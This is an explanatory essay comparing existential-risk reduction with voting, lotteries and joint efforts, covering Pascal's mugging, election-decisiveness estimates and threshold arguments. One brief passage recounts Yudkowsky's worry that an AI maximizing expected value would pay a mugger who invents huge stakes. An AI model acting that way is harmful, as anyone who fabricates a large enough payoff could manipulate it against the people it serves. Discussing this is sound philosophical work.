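# Whether reducing existential risk can be compared to voting, buying a lottery ticket or joining a collective effort

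## What is being compared, and why small chances are in dispute

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples include large asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Some people give money to lower these risks and others spend their careers on it, but hardly any of them can expect to be the person who prevents the catastrophe. If a researcher joins the effort, the catastrophe might never have been going to happen, her colleagues might have prevented it without her, or it might happen despite all their work. In any of these cases, her joining doesn't change the outcome.

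People disagree about whether this counts against doing the work. Defenders point out that few people think it foolish to vote or wear a seat belt, even though a voter almost never decides an election and a driver almost never needs the belt. Critics think the work is more like buying a lottery ticket, or paying a stranger who promises the impossible. All of these acts have a small chance of a large effect, but they differ in many other ways, and the disagreement is largely over which differences matter.

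### One donor and a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give a few thousand dollars to help prevent some catastrophe. In this example, which uses invented figures, the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening if she keeps the money, and her gift would lower that to 9.9999 percent. The 10 percent is the baseline risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens if the person in question does nothing. The possible futures then fall into four groups.

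| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe, whether she gives or not | 90% |
| Catastrophe, whether she gives or not | 9.9999% |
| No catastrophe if she gives, catastrophe if she does not | 0.0001% |
| Catastrophe if she gives, no catastrophe if she does not | 0% |

The 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, is her chance of making a difference, which is the probability that the outcome will be good if she acts and bad if she doesn't. The zero is an assumption, since real contributions can also backfire. When they can, the relevant number is the net chance, which is the chance of preventing the catastrophe minus the chance of causing it.

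The baseline risk is the sum of 9.9999 percent and 0.0001 percent, since keeping the money ends in catastrophe in both sets of futures. One person's chance of averting the catastrophe can't exceed this baseline, so nobody has a 20 percent chance of averting something that was only 10 percent likely to happen. But that chance can be much smaller than the baseline, and a given person may be able to do next to nothing about a very probable catastrophe.

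To decide whether to give, the donor must weigh a small chance against a large stake. The standard method is to calculate expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate it with a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 and declining it has an expected value of zero, so the theory recommends taking it. If we count only the eight billion or so people now alive and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the donor's gift saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the same money would certainly save one life through a malaria charity, the gift to reduce the risk has 8,000 times the expected value. But there is a 99.9999 percent probability that it will have no effect on whether the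 catastrophe happens.

Many people will accept that, perhaps uneasily. But the same arithmetic applies to a chance of one in a quadrillion with a proportionally larger stake, and at that point a lot of them stop trusting it.

### Pascal's mugging

Their reason for stopping usually goes back to a thought experiment named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to wager on God if God's existence has any positive probability. One reply is that there are many possible gods, whose rival infinite rewards cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) gives a version without infinities, in which it is much harder to make the possibilities cancel out. A stranger claims that our world is a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He asks for five dollars and says that if he does not get it, he will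 use these powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The four arrows in the stranger's threat are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows give 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a threat becomes less credible in proportion to its size, which would be an obvious reason to dismiss it. He bases this doubt on Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can raise the stakes enormously while adding hardly anything to the length of his story, and the stakes grow far faster than the probability falls. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros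 to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3. It troubled Yudkowsky that an AI built to do this calculation would pay, whereas a person would laugh and walk on. He was sure that he himself would not pay, but admitted that he had no satisfactory account of why.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue with numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, but he refuses even an offer of 2,000 times the contents because he finds the larger promise less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the probability that the man has the powers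 and will also deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's Pascal already believes that twice as many happy days are twice as good, without limit, and he rejects both risk aversion and any discount for later benefits. Each of these positions has defenders, and Pascal supplies the probability himself. The mugger only has to ask for it and then name a large enough reward. Hájek and Jackson add that the mugger is not necessary. There is some tiny probability that a random person in a stadium has the same powers and would reward a gift in the same way, so by this reasoning Pascal should offer his wallet to one stranger after another. But some of them might use their powers to make him miserable instead, and once he counts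 possibilities like these, it becomes hard to see how the calculation will come out.

So a person who faithfully maximizes expected value seems open to manipulation by anyone who can invent a large enough payoff. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, mentions people who took this lesson from the story and stopped using expected value for tiny chances of enormous payoffs. One alternative is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions.

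The general view behind Pascal's surrender is called fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good, however large, some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good is better. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a fanatic must hold that some good is so great that a 1-in-10,000 chance of it is better than saving 1,000 people from malaria for certain. This sounds absurd to many people, but several theorems have made it harder to reject than it looks.

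*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) makes the mugger's case relevant to the donor by replacing magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, that it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and that buying one more pint will keep the laboratory running. This Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, given the plague, gives the story about the pint one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for both. But if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people may yet live, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of going extinct later anyway, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. That is still about 2,000 days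 of somebody's life for the price of a beer, so Pascal buys the pint. (The mugger miscalculates the figure as 200 days.)

The future population in this story comes from published work on existential risk, and people use the same kind of estimate to argue for reducing that risk. A critic can therefore object that the donor, like the man in the pub, is appealing to a small chance of affecting vast stakes.

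### A high risk does not make a high chance

People who work on existential risk often answer that the probabilities involved are not small. Those who worry about AI, for instance, may put the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", at 10 percent or more. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, April 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this answer fails.

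Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails, and that everybody knows this. A stranger in a dark alley tells someone that he can make the coin land heads and will do so in exchange for their wallet. That person thinks there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that the stranger is telling the truth, a bajillion being a joke word for some enormous number. The stranger replies that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. He adds that this cannot be a Pascal's mugging, because the outcome he offers to avert is not improbable: the probability of hell is 50 percent.

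Nobody would hand over a wallet for that reason. The 50 percent is the baseline risk, and it is just as high for people who have never met the stranger. Handing over the wallet could change the result from tails to heads only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of both is half of one in a bajillion. With ten bajillion people at stake, that saves five people in expectation. The offer has the same structure as Bostrom's, with a minute chance, a huge stake and an expected value that favours paying.

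The story doesn't depend on its religious setting. Thornley's post also appears on LessWrong, another web forum, where one commenter remarks that an asteroid with a 50:50 chance of hitting the Earth would work as well as God's coin. The mugger would then offer to deflect the asteroid in exchange for a wallet.

It matters who is being asked to act. Another reader of that copy pointed out that people often cite the high risk when discussing what a society or government should do. The argument then also needs the premise that if the risk is high, the government has a good chance of averting it, and both sides of the exchange were content to leave that premise unstated. The same premise about one person is much more doubtful. Thornley himself does not believe AI safety work is a mugging, because he thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is far better than the stranger's. That claim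 needs separate evidence, because a high baseline risk does not establish it.

### Three comparisons, and what an analogy has to show

If the donor's chance of making a difference is what counts, it makes sense to ask what people think of other acts with a small chance of success. Critics compare the donation to a lottery ticket. The buyer pays a little for a tiny chance of winning a great deal, and will almost certainly win nothing. But unlike the chance offered by the man in the alley, the buyer's chance is a well-grounded probability, meaning one supported by frequencies or a tested model, and so is unlikely to be wrong by orders of magnitude.

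Defenders prefer the comparison with voting, as Wiblin does. A vote is decisive if the election would have gone the other way without it, and each voter in a large electorate has a small chance of casting a decisive vote. The remaining comparison is with a joint effort, whose success depends on many people's contributions. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, mentions petitions and protests, where one more signature or protester is similarly unlikely to change the outcome. People who favour this comparison often worry about collective defeat, in which the members of a group each follow a rule and together achieve its aim less well than if they had not. For example, if everybody ignores small chances, perhaps nobody signs the petition.

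Each comparison is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such arguments. A familiar case (the source) resembles another case (the target) in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. For example, the source might be voting, the target might be donating to prevent a catastrophe, and the further feature might be that the act is reasonable.

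A long list of resemblances is not enough to make an analogy hold. One of the encyclopedia's examples comes from English and Scottish law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no opportunity to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repairs made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman's case lacked the feature on which the duty of care rested.

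Philosophers describe the requirement in slightly different ways. Freeman says that the further property must clearly follow from the properties the two cases share, though other considerations can still defeat the inference. Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, treats analogies of this sort in law and ethics as deductive. On his account, two people who agree about a familiar case identify the principle that best explains their agreement, and if it also covers the new case, they must judge that case the same way to be consistent. Here the two accounts amount to much the same requirement, that the cases share whatever makes the familiar act reasonable.

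So anyone who makes the comparison has to explain why the familiar act is reasonable, and people who agree that it is may have quite different reasons. If voting makes sense because a small chance of deciding the election is worth having when so much depends on the result, the same principle may well apply to the donor. If it makes sense because citizens owe it to one another to take part, the donor needs a similar obligation, and the size of her chance may not matter. A critic who compares her donation to a lottery ticket must likewise explain why buying the ticket is a mistake. The ticket may be a bad buy because it costs more than its expected return, or because it is foolish to pay for anything so improbable. Only someone who holds the second view can condemn the donor simply because her chance is small.

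## How one person's chance arises in a lottery, an election and a joint effort

A lottery player, a voter and a donor might all face odds of one in a million, but for different reasons. The player's odds depend on the rules of the lottery, the voter's on how close the election is likely to be, and the donor's on how much everyone else achieves without her.

### The lottery

If organisers sell N raffle tickets and draw one winner, each ticket has a 1/N chance of winning. With a million tickets at $2 each and a $1 million prize, a ticket returns $1 on average, so buyers lose an average of $1 per ticket. Most lotteries are a bad bet in this sense because the organisers pay for the prizes out of ticket sales and keep some of the money.

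For her $2 the buyer gets a chance to have the prize instead of someone else. If she stays at home and another person buys her ticket, one person still wins and the prize is just as large. So her purchase has a one-in-a-million chance of changing who wins and no chance of changing whether anybody does. If the organisers print an extra ticket for her, everyone else's chance drops a little, from 1/N to 1/(N + 1). (Lotteries where players choose their own numbers differ slightly, because some draws have no winner and an extra ticket makes that less likely. But hardly anyone buys a ticket so that the jackpot will go to somebody.)

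The donor would be just as happy for someone else to prevent the catastrophe. She gives because she thinks her money makes it more likely that somebody will.

### Voters as coins

In an election between two candidates, A and B, where an even number n of other people vote, one more vote decides the result when the others split exactly in half. The simplest way to calculate the probability of such a tie is to assume that each of the others votes independently and chooses A with probability p. According to the blog post *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), most papers on the question use a model of this kind.

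If the n other voters are modelled as fair coins (p = 0.5), the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πn)). For a million other voters, that is 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250. But if each coin has a 51 percent chance of landing on A, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. The change in p multiplies the original figure by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49) to the power of n/2, and 0.9996 to the power of 500,000 is roughly 10⁻⁸⁷. The drop is this large because A's share of a million independent coins has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, which puts an even split 20 standard deviations away from the expected 51 percent.

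Neither answer fits real elections. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that in the fair-coin model the margin between the candidates has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points when a million people vote. Real elections of that size usually have much wider margins, so the fair-coin model makes ties look too likely. The 51 percent version makes them look too unlikely, because it treats p as known to be 0.51, when nobody knows before an election whether it is 0.50, 0.51 or 0.52. Voters also react to the same news and candidates, so their choices tend to shift together and don't average out the way coin tosses do.

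### Voters in a forecast

A better method starts from a forecast of A's share of the vote. Let f be the probability density of that forecast, so that f(0.5) measures how much probability the forecast puts close to an even split. With n voters, the possible shares are 1/n apart, so the chance of an exactly even split is about f(0.5)/n.

Suppose again that a million people vote and that A should get 51 percent, but that the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its density at an even split is

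f(0.5) = e^(−(0.01/0.02)²/2) / (0.02 × √(2π)) ≈ 17.6.

Dividing by a million gives about 1.8 in 100,000, or 1 in 57,000. The coin model gave 1 in 10⁹⁰ for the same expected lead, and the only change here is the added uncertainty about the result. If the forecast for A is 55 percent with the same spread, the chance is about 1 in 1.1 million. At 60 percent it is about 1 in 13 billion, though that figure depends heavily on whether the tail of the forecast follows a bell curve.

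Strictly, f(0.5)/n is the chance that the result depends on which way a person votes. If a coin toss settles ties, the person's chance of changing the result by voting rather than staying at home is half as large. This factor of two makes little difference to such rough estimates.

The two models also differ in how fast the chance of a decisive vote falls as the electorate grows. If the number of voters quadruples, the chance halves in the fair-coin model but falls to a quarter in the forecast model, as long as the forecast stays equally wide. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the fair-coin model's square-root rule against elections in the United States and Europe. They rejected it and found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. The altruistic case for voting relies on this result, because if the number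 of people who stand to gain grows with the number of voters, the smaller chance and the larger stake roughly cancel.

Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) argue in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* that data on ordinary elections can help estimate the chance of an event that has hardly ever happened, such as a tie. They report that about 20,000 contested elections to the House of Representatives over a century produced no ties, but about 500 had margins under 1,000 votes. If those 500 were spread evenly across the 2,000 or so possible margins, from 1,000 votes one way to 1,000 votes the other, we would expect an average of 0.25 elections at each exact margin, including zero. The chance of a tie in one House race would then be about 1 in 80,000, so the absence of ties is unsurprising.

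### Estimates for presidential elections

American presidential elections add a second stage. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. A voter is decisive only if her state is tied and its electoral votes settle the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both probabilities from state forecasts a week before the 2008 election and multiplied them. An average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

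Pierre-Antoine Kremp (2016), who ran an open-source election forecast, repeated the calculation for the contest between Clinton and Trump. He simulated the election many times and counted how often each state was critical, meaning that its electoral votes could change the winner. He then estimated the chance of a tie within the state using only those simulations, because a swing state is more likely to be close when the national race is close. Pennsylvania had a 17 percent chance of being critical and, if it was, a 1 in 400,000 chance of a tie, so a vote there had about a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding the election. New Hampshire had only a 4 percent chance of being critical, but it is small and was closely divided, so a vote there had a 1 in 1 million chance. California had a 61 percent chance of being critical but almost no chance of a tie, so a vote there had a 1 in 7 billion chance.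 A vote in Oklahoma had the lowest chance, at 1 in 30 billion.

Gelman (2016) considers the figures near 1 in a million pretty solid, since counting the realistic outcomes in a state gives similar numbers, but he calls those near 1 in a billion speculative. One of his readers objected that hacking, fraud or a court case was far more likely to decide a close election than a single vote. Gelman replied that if such an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a voter's chance only drops from 1 in a million to 0.999 in a million. A voter can also still decide the election if there is a recount, because her vote may be the one that triggers it.

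The reader's better version of the objection was that cheats would concentrate on close races and push them away from a tie. But if they can shift the margin by 5,000 votes towards one candidate, an honest vote becomes decisive when the other candidate would otherwise be about 5,000 votes ahead. In a large state, a forecast will usually make that lead about as likely as a tie, so the cheating hardly changes the chance that an honest vote is decisive.

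In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) used figures published by the forecaster Nate Silver. Adding one percentage point to Harris's margin in Pennsylvania (about 68,000 votes) raised her chance of becoming president by about 2 percentage points, which is 1 in 3.4 million for each extra vote. He estimated 1 in 6 million for a typical swing-state vote. He made these estimates about two months before the election. When he repeated the exercise in the last week, he got roughly 1 in 1 million for Pennsylvania, because the race had stayed close and Pennsylvania still looked like the state most likely to decide it.

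Neyman was replying to people who had drawn a much more optimistic conclusion from past results. Biden won in 2020 by a combined 42,918 votes in three states, but it would be too optimistic to infer that a swing-state vote has something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of mattering. Neyman put the chance of another election within 100,000 votes at only 20 to 25 percent, and even in such an election nobody would know beforehand which votes to go after. In August 2020 a well-informed volunteer would probably have gone to Pennsylvania, but Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin settled the election.

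### How many voters are decisive at once

When one vote is decisive, many others are too. If A beats B by 500,001 votes to 500,000, each of A's supporters, but none of B's, could have changed the result by voting for the other candidate. If A wins by three votes or more, no single voter could have changed it.

An election has either no decisive voters or a very large number. In the example with the 51 percent forecast, the probability of a one-vote majority for either side is about 3.5 in 100,000, and such a result would make half a million people decisive. The expected number of decisive voters is therefore nearly 18, even though there will almost certainly be none.

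### Many separate attempts

A joint effort's chance of success is easiest to calculate when people work separately and a single success is enough. Suppose 50,000 researchers are each looking for a way to prevent some catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, whatever the others do. If n researchers each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is 99.3 percent.

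A given researcher makes a difference only if she succeeds and everybody else fails. The probability of that is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which in this case is about 7 in 10 million. She has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a solution, but there is more than a 99 percent chance that somebody else finds one anyway. The table shows how her probability of making a difference changes with the size of the group.

| Researchers | Chance that the group succeeds | One researcher's chance of making a difference | Expected number of decisive researchers |
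|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 220 million | 0.0005 |

At most one researcher can be decisive here, because if two succeed, neither was necessary. In an election, by contrast, a one-vote majority makes half the electorate decisive. With 50,000 researchers, there is a 96 percent chance that at least two succeed, so dividing the group's 99.3 percent chance of success by its 50,000 members overstates each member's chance of being decisive. The result, 1 in 50,000, is about 30 times too high.

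Like the coin model of voting, the calculation is weak because it treats p as known. Suppose instead that the problem may be much harder than it looks, with an even chance that p is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The group's chance of success drops to 52 percent. But one researcher's chance of making a difference rises slightly, to about 8 in 10 million, because the others are now much less likely to succeed without her. Researchers' attempts are also not independent, because they read each other's work and make the same mistakes.

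### Risk that falls gradually with effort

Many contributions are part of a larger effort rather than separate attempts. A donation may pay for part of a laboratory or a few weeks of somebody's salary. It is then more natural to suppose that the risk falls smoothly as total effort grows, and that the earliest contributions usually reduce it most because people take the best opportunities first.

Suppose a catastrophe initially has a 10 percent probability, and every $100 million spent on prevention halves it. After $300 million, the risk is 1.25 percent. The spending has removed 8.75 percentage points of risk, an average of a 1 in 340,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe for every $10,000. But the next $10,000 has only a 1 in 1.2 million chance, less than a third of the average. A fundraiser who divides what a field has achieved by what it has spent may therefore be right about the past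 and still mislead the next donor. The donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much her own contribution adds to everyone else's.

Returns don't always diminish, because some projects are of no use until they are complete. Fennell (2020), in *Visibility and Indivisibility in Resource Arrangements*, discusses bridges, pipelines and wildlife corridors as examples. The early payments for a bridge bring no benefit until the last one completes it.

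### Thresholds and buffers

When an effect comes only at a threshold, it can seem that no single contribution matters. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers this problem from the standpoint of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher does not notice one sale more or less, but Kagan supposes that he orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. The shopper then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. This is true for any crate size, because if the butcher orders T chickens for every T he sells, she has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer.

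Kagan at first speaks as if only the twenty-fifth customer makes a difference, but he then corrects this. If the shop sells 67 chickens in a day, even the fiftieth customer makes no difference, because without her the next customer would have completed the second crate. If it sells exactly 75, every customer makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had stayed away. So, as in the election, either nobody is decisive or everybody who contributed is. Since the shopper doesn't know the day's total, she still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

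That last step works only if she knows nothing in particular about the total. Kagan accepts that if reliable informants told her that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, the expected harm of her purchase would be zero. He thinks such cases are rare, but Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks they are normal.

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest for firewood. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 5,000 extra the next time. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase would cause about one more shirt to be printed. But someone who knows Richard's sales record knows that the total will almost certainly not be 18,001, the only total at which a single purchase makes a difference. If his monthly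 sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of exactly that total is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a shirt per purchase.

Budolfson believes that real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food. Ranchers respond to a bad market by feeding their cattle less, and those who lease public land tend to raise as many animals as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. He argues that the buffers need not be large, as long as we can be sure they exist. He compares them to an election in which voters have very reliable information that one candidate is ahead, although he accepts that real voters may not have such good information.

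The two philosophers are applying the same rule to different facts. The chance of triggering an effect is the probability that the total lands exactly on a threshold, just as the chance of a decisive vote is the probability of an even split. If a butcher might sell anywhere from 60 to 140 chickens, that range contains several thresholds and the shopper doesn't know how close she is to one, so Kagan's average is about right. Richard's only threshold is well outside the range of his likely sales. In a presidential election, Kagan's averaging would give a roughly correct chance of a decisive vote in New Hampshire, but one that is far too high in Oklahoma.

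The existence of buffers doesn't show that a contribution is useless unless one also knows that the present total is far from the edge of a buffer. Allan Gibbard, whom Budolfson quotes, noted that what a large group achieves is the sum of the differences its members make as they join one at a time. If the total is large, some of those differences must be large too. For example, Richard's first 18,000 customers have no effect on his printing, but the next one leads him to print 5,000 shirts.

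*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, adds that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are often equally good reasons for the group. If Richard's admirers could never find more than 500 extra customers, those customers would not change his output even if they all acted together. This suggests that buffers need not create a conflict between the individual's reasons and the group's, though it doesn't restore the average effect that Kagan wanted.

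McBride (2003) studied goods that a group gets only if its total contributions pass a threshold that the members don't know exactly. In his model, wider uncertainty about the threshold makes people contribute more if the good is valuable enough and less if it is not worth much. Wider uncertainty makes the most likely thresholds a little less likely and extreme ones more likely, and when the good is very valuable, people will contribute enough to meet even an unlikely, high threshold. When McBride tested this in an experiment, the participants only partly behaved as he had predicted and did not maximize their expected payoffs, but they did contribute more when they thought their own contribution was more likely to be pivotal.

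### All-or-nothing outcomes and gradual harms

Extinction, like an election victory, either happens or does not, but much of the damage from climate change comes in degrees. Slightly less warming means somewhat fewer deaths from heat and somewhat less flooding, so a person's emissions cuts can help without being decisive. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who has surveyed the literature on collective harm, distinguishes cases with an extremely small chance of making a difference from cases with a chance of making only a tiny difference. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post on the same blog, discusses this distinction. Voting is her example of a tiny chance, and emissions seem to belong with the tiny differences.

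People sometimes estimate the harm one person does to the climate by multiplying the total harm by her share of all emissions. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that this doesn't calculate expected utility, because it leaves out the probability of the effects. The result is an average, like the fundraiser's figure for the effect of $10,000 in the earlier example. The next $10,000 did less good than that average, but if damage accelerates as the planet warms, one more tonne of carbon dioxide does more harm than the average tonne.

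The line between gradual and sudden harm is also sometimes unclear. Kagan describes a fishing village in which nobody's extra fish seems to matter, until several dozen people have each taken one and the stock collapses. Fennell likewise says that many environmental goals depend on staying above or below a critical level. A person's emissions may therefore cause a tiny, nearly certain harm and also carry a tiny chance of triggering a large one.

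Kagan goes further and argues that no harm can build up from steps that each make no difference to anybody. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If he could not tell any setting from the next, he would have to give the same answer with one switch on, then with two, and so on up to a thousand, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must change what he feels. If this is right, the seemingly gradual harm is another threshold case, and anyone who flips a switch has a small chance of making a noticeable difference. Budolfson mentions that Nefsky has raised important objections to this part of Kagan's view.

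In terms of expected value, a tiny but certain benefit can be worth as much as a tiny chance of a huge one. Peter Singer, in another passage that Budolfson quotes, says that under utilitarianism, saving ten chickens for certain is as good as a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000. But someone who ignores very small probabilities could still cut her emissions, because she would be fairly sure of doing a little good, and refuse to donate to reduce extinction risk, because her donation would almost certainly make no difference.

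The table sets out the main differences between these cases.

| Case | Who gains | How many people can be decisive at once | Whether contributions compete | How well people know the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | The winner | One, and only over who gets the prize | Yes, each extra ticket lowers the other players' chances | Exactly, from the rules |
| Election | Everyone the result affects | None, or every voter on the winning side | Opposing votes cancel out, while votes for the same candidate add up | Fairly well in close states, poorly in safe ones |
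| Separate attempts, where one success is enough | Everyone the catastrophe would harm | At most one | Yes, each success makes the others unnecessary | Well only if similar attempts have a track record |
| Effort that must pass a threshold | Everyone who benefits from the goal | None, or everyone who contributed | No, they depend on one another until the total passes the threshold | As well as people can predict the total and the threshold |
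| Reducing a gradual harm | Everyone exposed to the harm | Everyone, each for a small part of the harm | Sometimes, if earlier efforts use up the easiest reductions | Often well for the direction of the effect, less well for its size |

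## The view that reducing existential risk is like voting or wearing a seat belt

Defenders of work on existential risk have drawn their comparisons mainly from elections, safety engineering and everyday precautions.

### Wiblin's argument from campaigning

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin uses the familiar example of a volunteer on a US presidential campaign. Based on the difference in vote totals and the number of active campaigners, he estimates that one volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Later estimates for single votes suggest that this range is reasonable, though its upper end is a little high. Neyman estimated that a typical swing-state vote in 2024 had a 1 in 6 million chance of deciding the election, so a volunteer who brought in ten extra votes had about a 1 in 600,000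 chance. She would have needed 60 extra votes to reach 1 in 100,000.

A president has great power over global problems, so a volunteer who swung a presidential election could do enormous good. People disagree about whether campaigning is worth the effort. Some may think that the candidates are too similar or that one volunteer's chance of changing the result is too small. But Wiblin had never heard anyone say that we must dismiss campaigning just because it offers a small chance of a large benefit.

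He then guesses that a talented person who spent her life trying to avert a major global catastrophe would have a chance of success only 10 to 100 times lower than the volunteer's, or between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. He doesn't derive the figure, and he asks readers who doubt it to accept it to keep the post short. Since he thinks the payoff is many orders of magnitude larger than that of any election, the career has the higher expected value.

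Wiblin doesn't see any point between the volunteer and the researcher at which we should stop trusting expected value, since neither case involves a near-zero chance or a near-infinite payoff. A critic who has no objection to the volunteer at 1 in 10 million, but objects to the researcher at 1 in a billion, has to explain what changed in between. Wiblin adds that with any cut-off, one person might have to refuse a project that a group of 100 should accept.

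Wiblin slightly overstates his case when he claims that nobody makes this objection to electoral work. *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, raises it about voting and lists Bostrom's dialogue as optional reading. But a philosophy class can raise an objection without accepting it, and Wiblin's argument only requires that most people find the objection unconvincing.

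If we count only people now alive, a career at the top of Wiblin's guessed range saves 8,000 lives in expectation, as many as the donor's gift in the opening example, and one at the bottom saves eight. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a figure of about $4,000 per life saved by giving out malaria bed nets. At that price, the career at the top does as much good as a $32 million donation, and the one at the bottom as much as a $32,000 donation, which many professionals could afford over a working life. So at the bottom of the range, the case for the career depends on counting future generations as well.

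Wiblin accepts that the expected value of this work may be lower than it looks. He thinks we should adjust the calculation for cognitive biases and for regression to the mean, since the most impressive estimates tend to be partly the product of error. But he thinks people who reject the calculation altogether mostly want to avoid a weird conclusion.

Some of his readers were not persuaded. One thought that expected values only make sense in aggregate, so Pascal should accept such an offer only if he expected about a quadrillion similar ones. Nobody can dedicate her life to a cause a quadrillion times, though this reader conceded that many people might each do so once. Another pointed out that a donor learns very little from a charity's claim to be the best use of money, since frauds and people who overrate themselves would claim the same. He suggested asking for solid achievements in mathematics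 or computer science, which a capable researcher could easily show and a fraud would not bother to acquire. A campaign volunteer needs such a test less because she already knows roughly how votes decide elections.

### The altruistic case for voting

Wiblin mostly takes it for granted that electoral work can be reasonable. But some of the usual reasons for voting would not justify a donation. *Utilitarianism and Voting*, an essay by the philosopher Zach Barnett, lists several: doing one's civic duty, expressing a preference, sharing in a winning effort, and avoiding complicity in a government's wrongs. These can all apply even if a vote has no chance of affecting the result. If they are the only good reasons to vote, the comparison with voting does not show that a small chance of changing an outcome is worth having.

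The altruistic case for voting supplies a reason of the right kind. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, start from a voter who cares about other people as well as herself. Since her chance of being decisive is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, we can write it as k/N, where k is larger in a closer race. Suppose the better candidate would benefit each of N people by an average of b dollars. The expected benefit of her vote to everyone is then

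(k/N) × (N × b) = k × b.

The size of the population cancels out.

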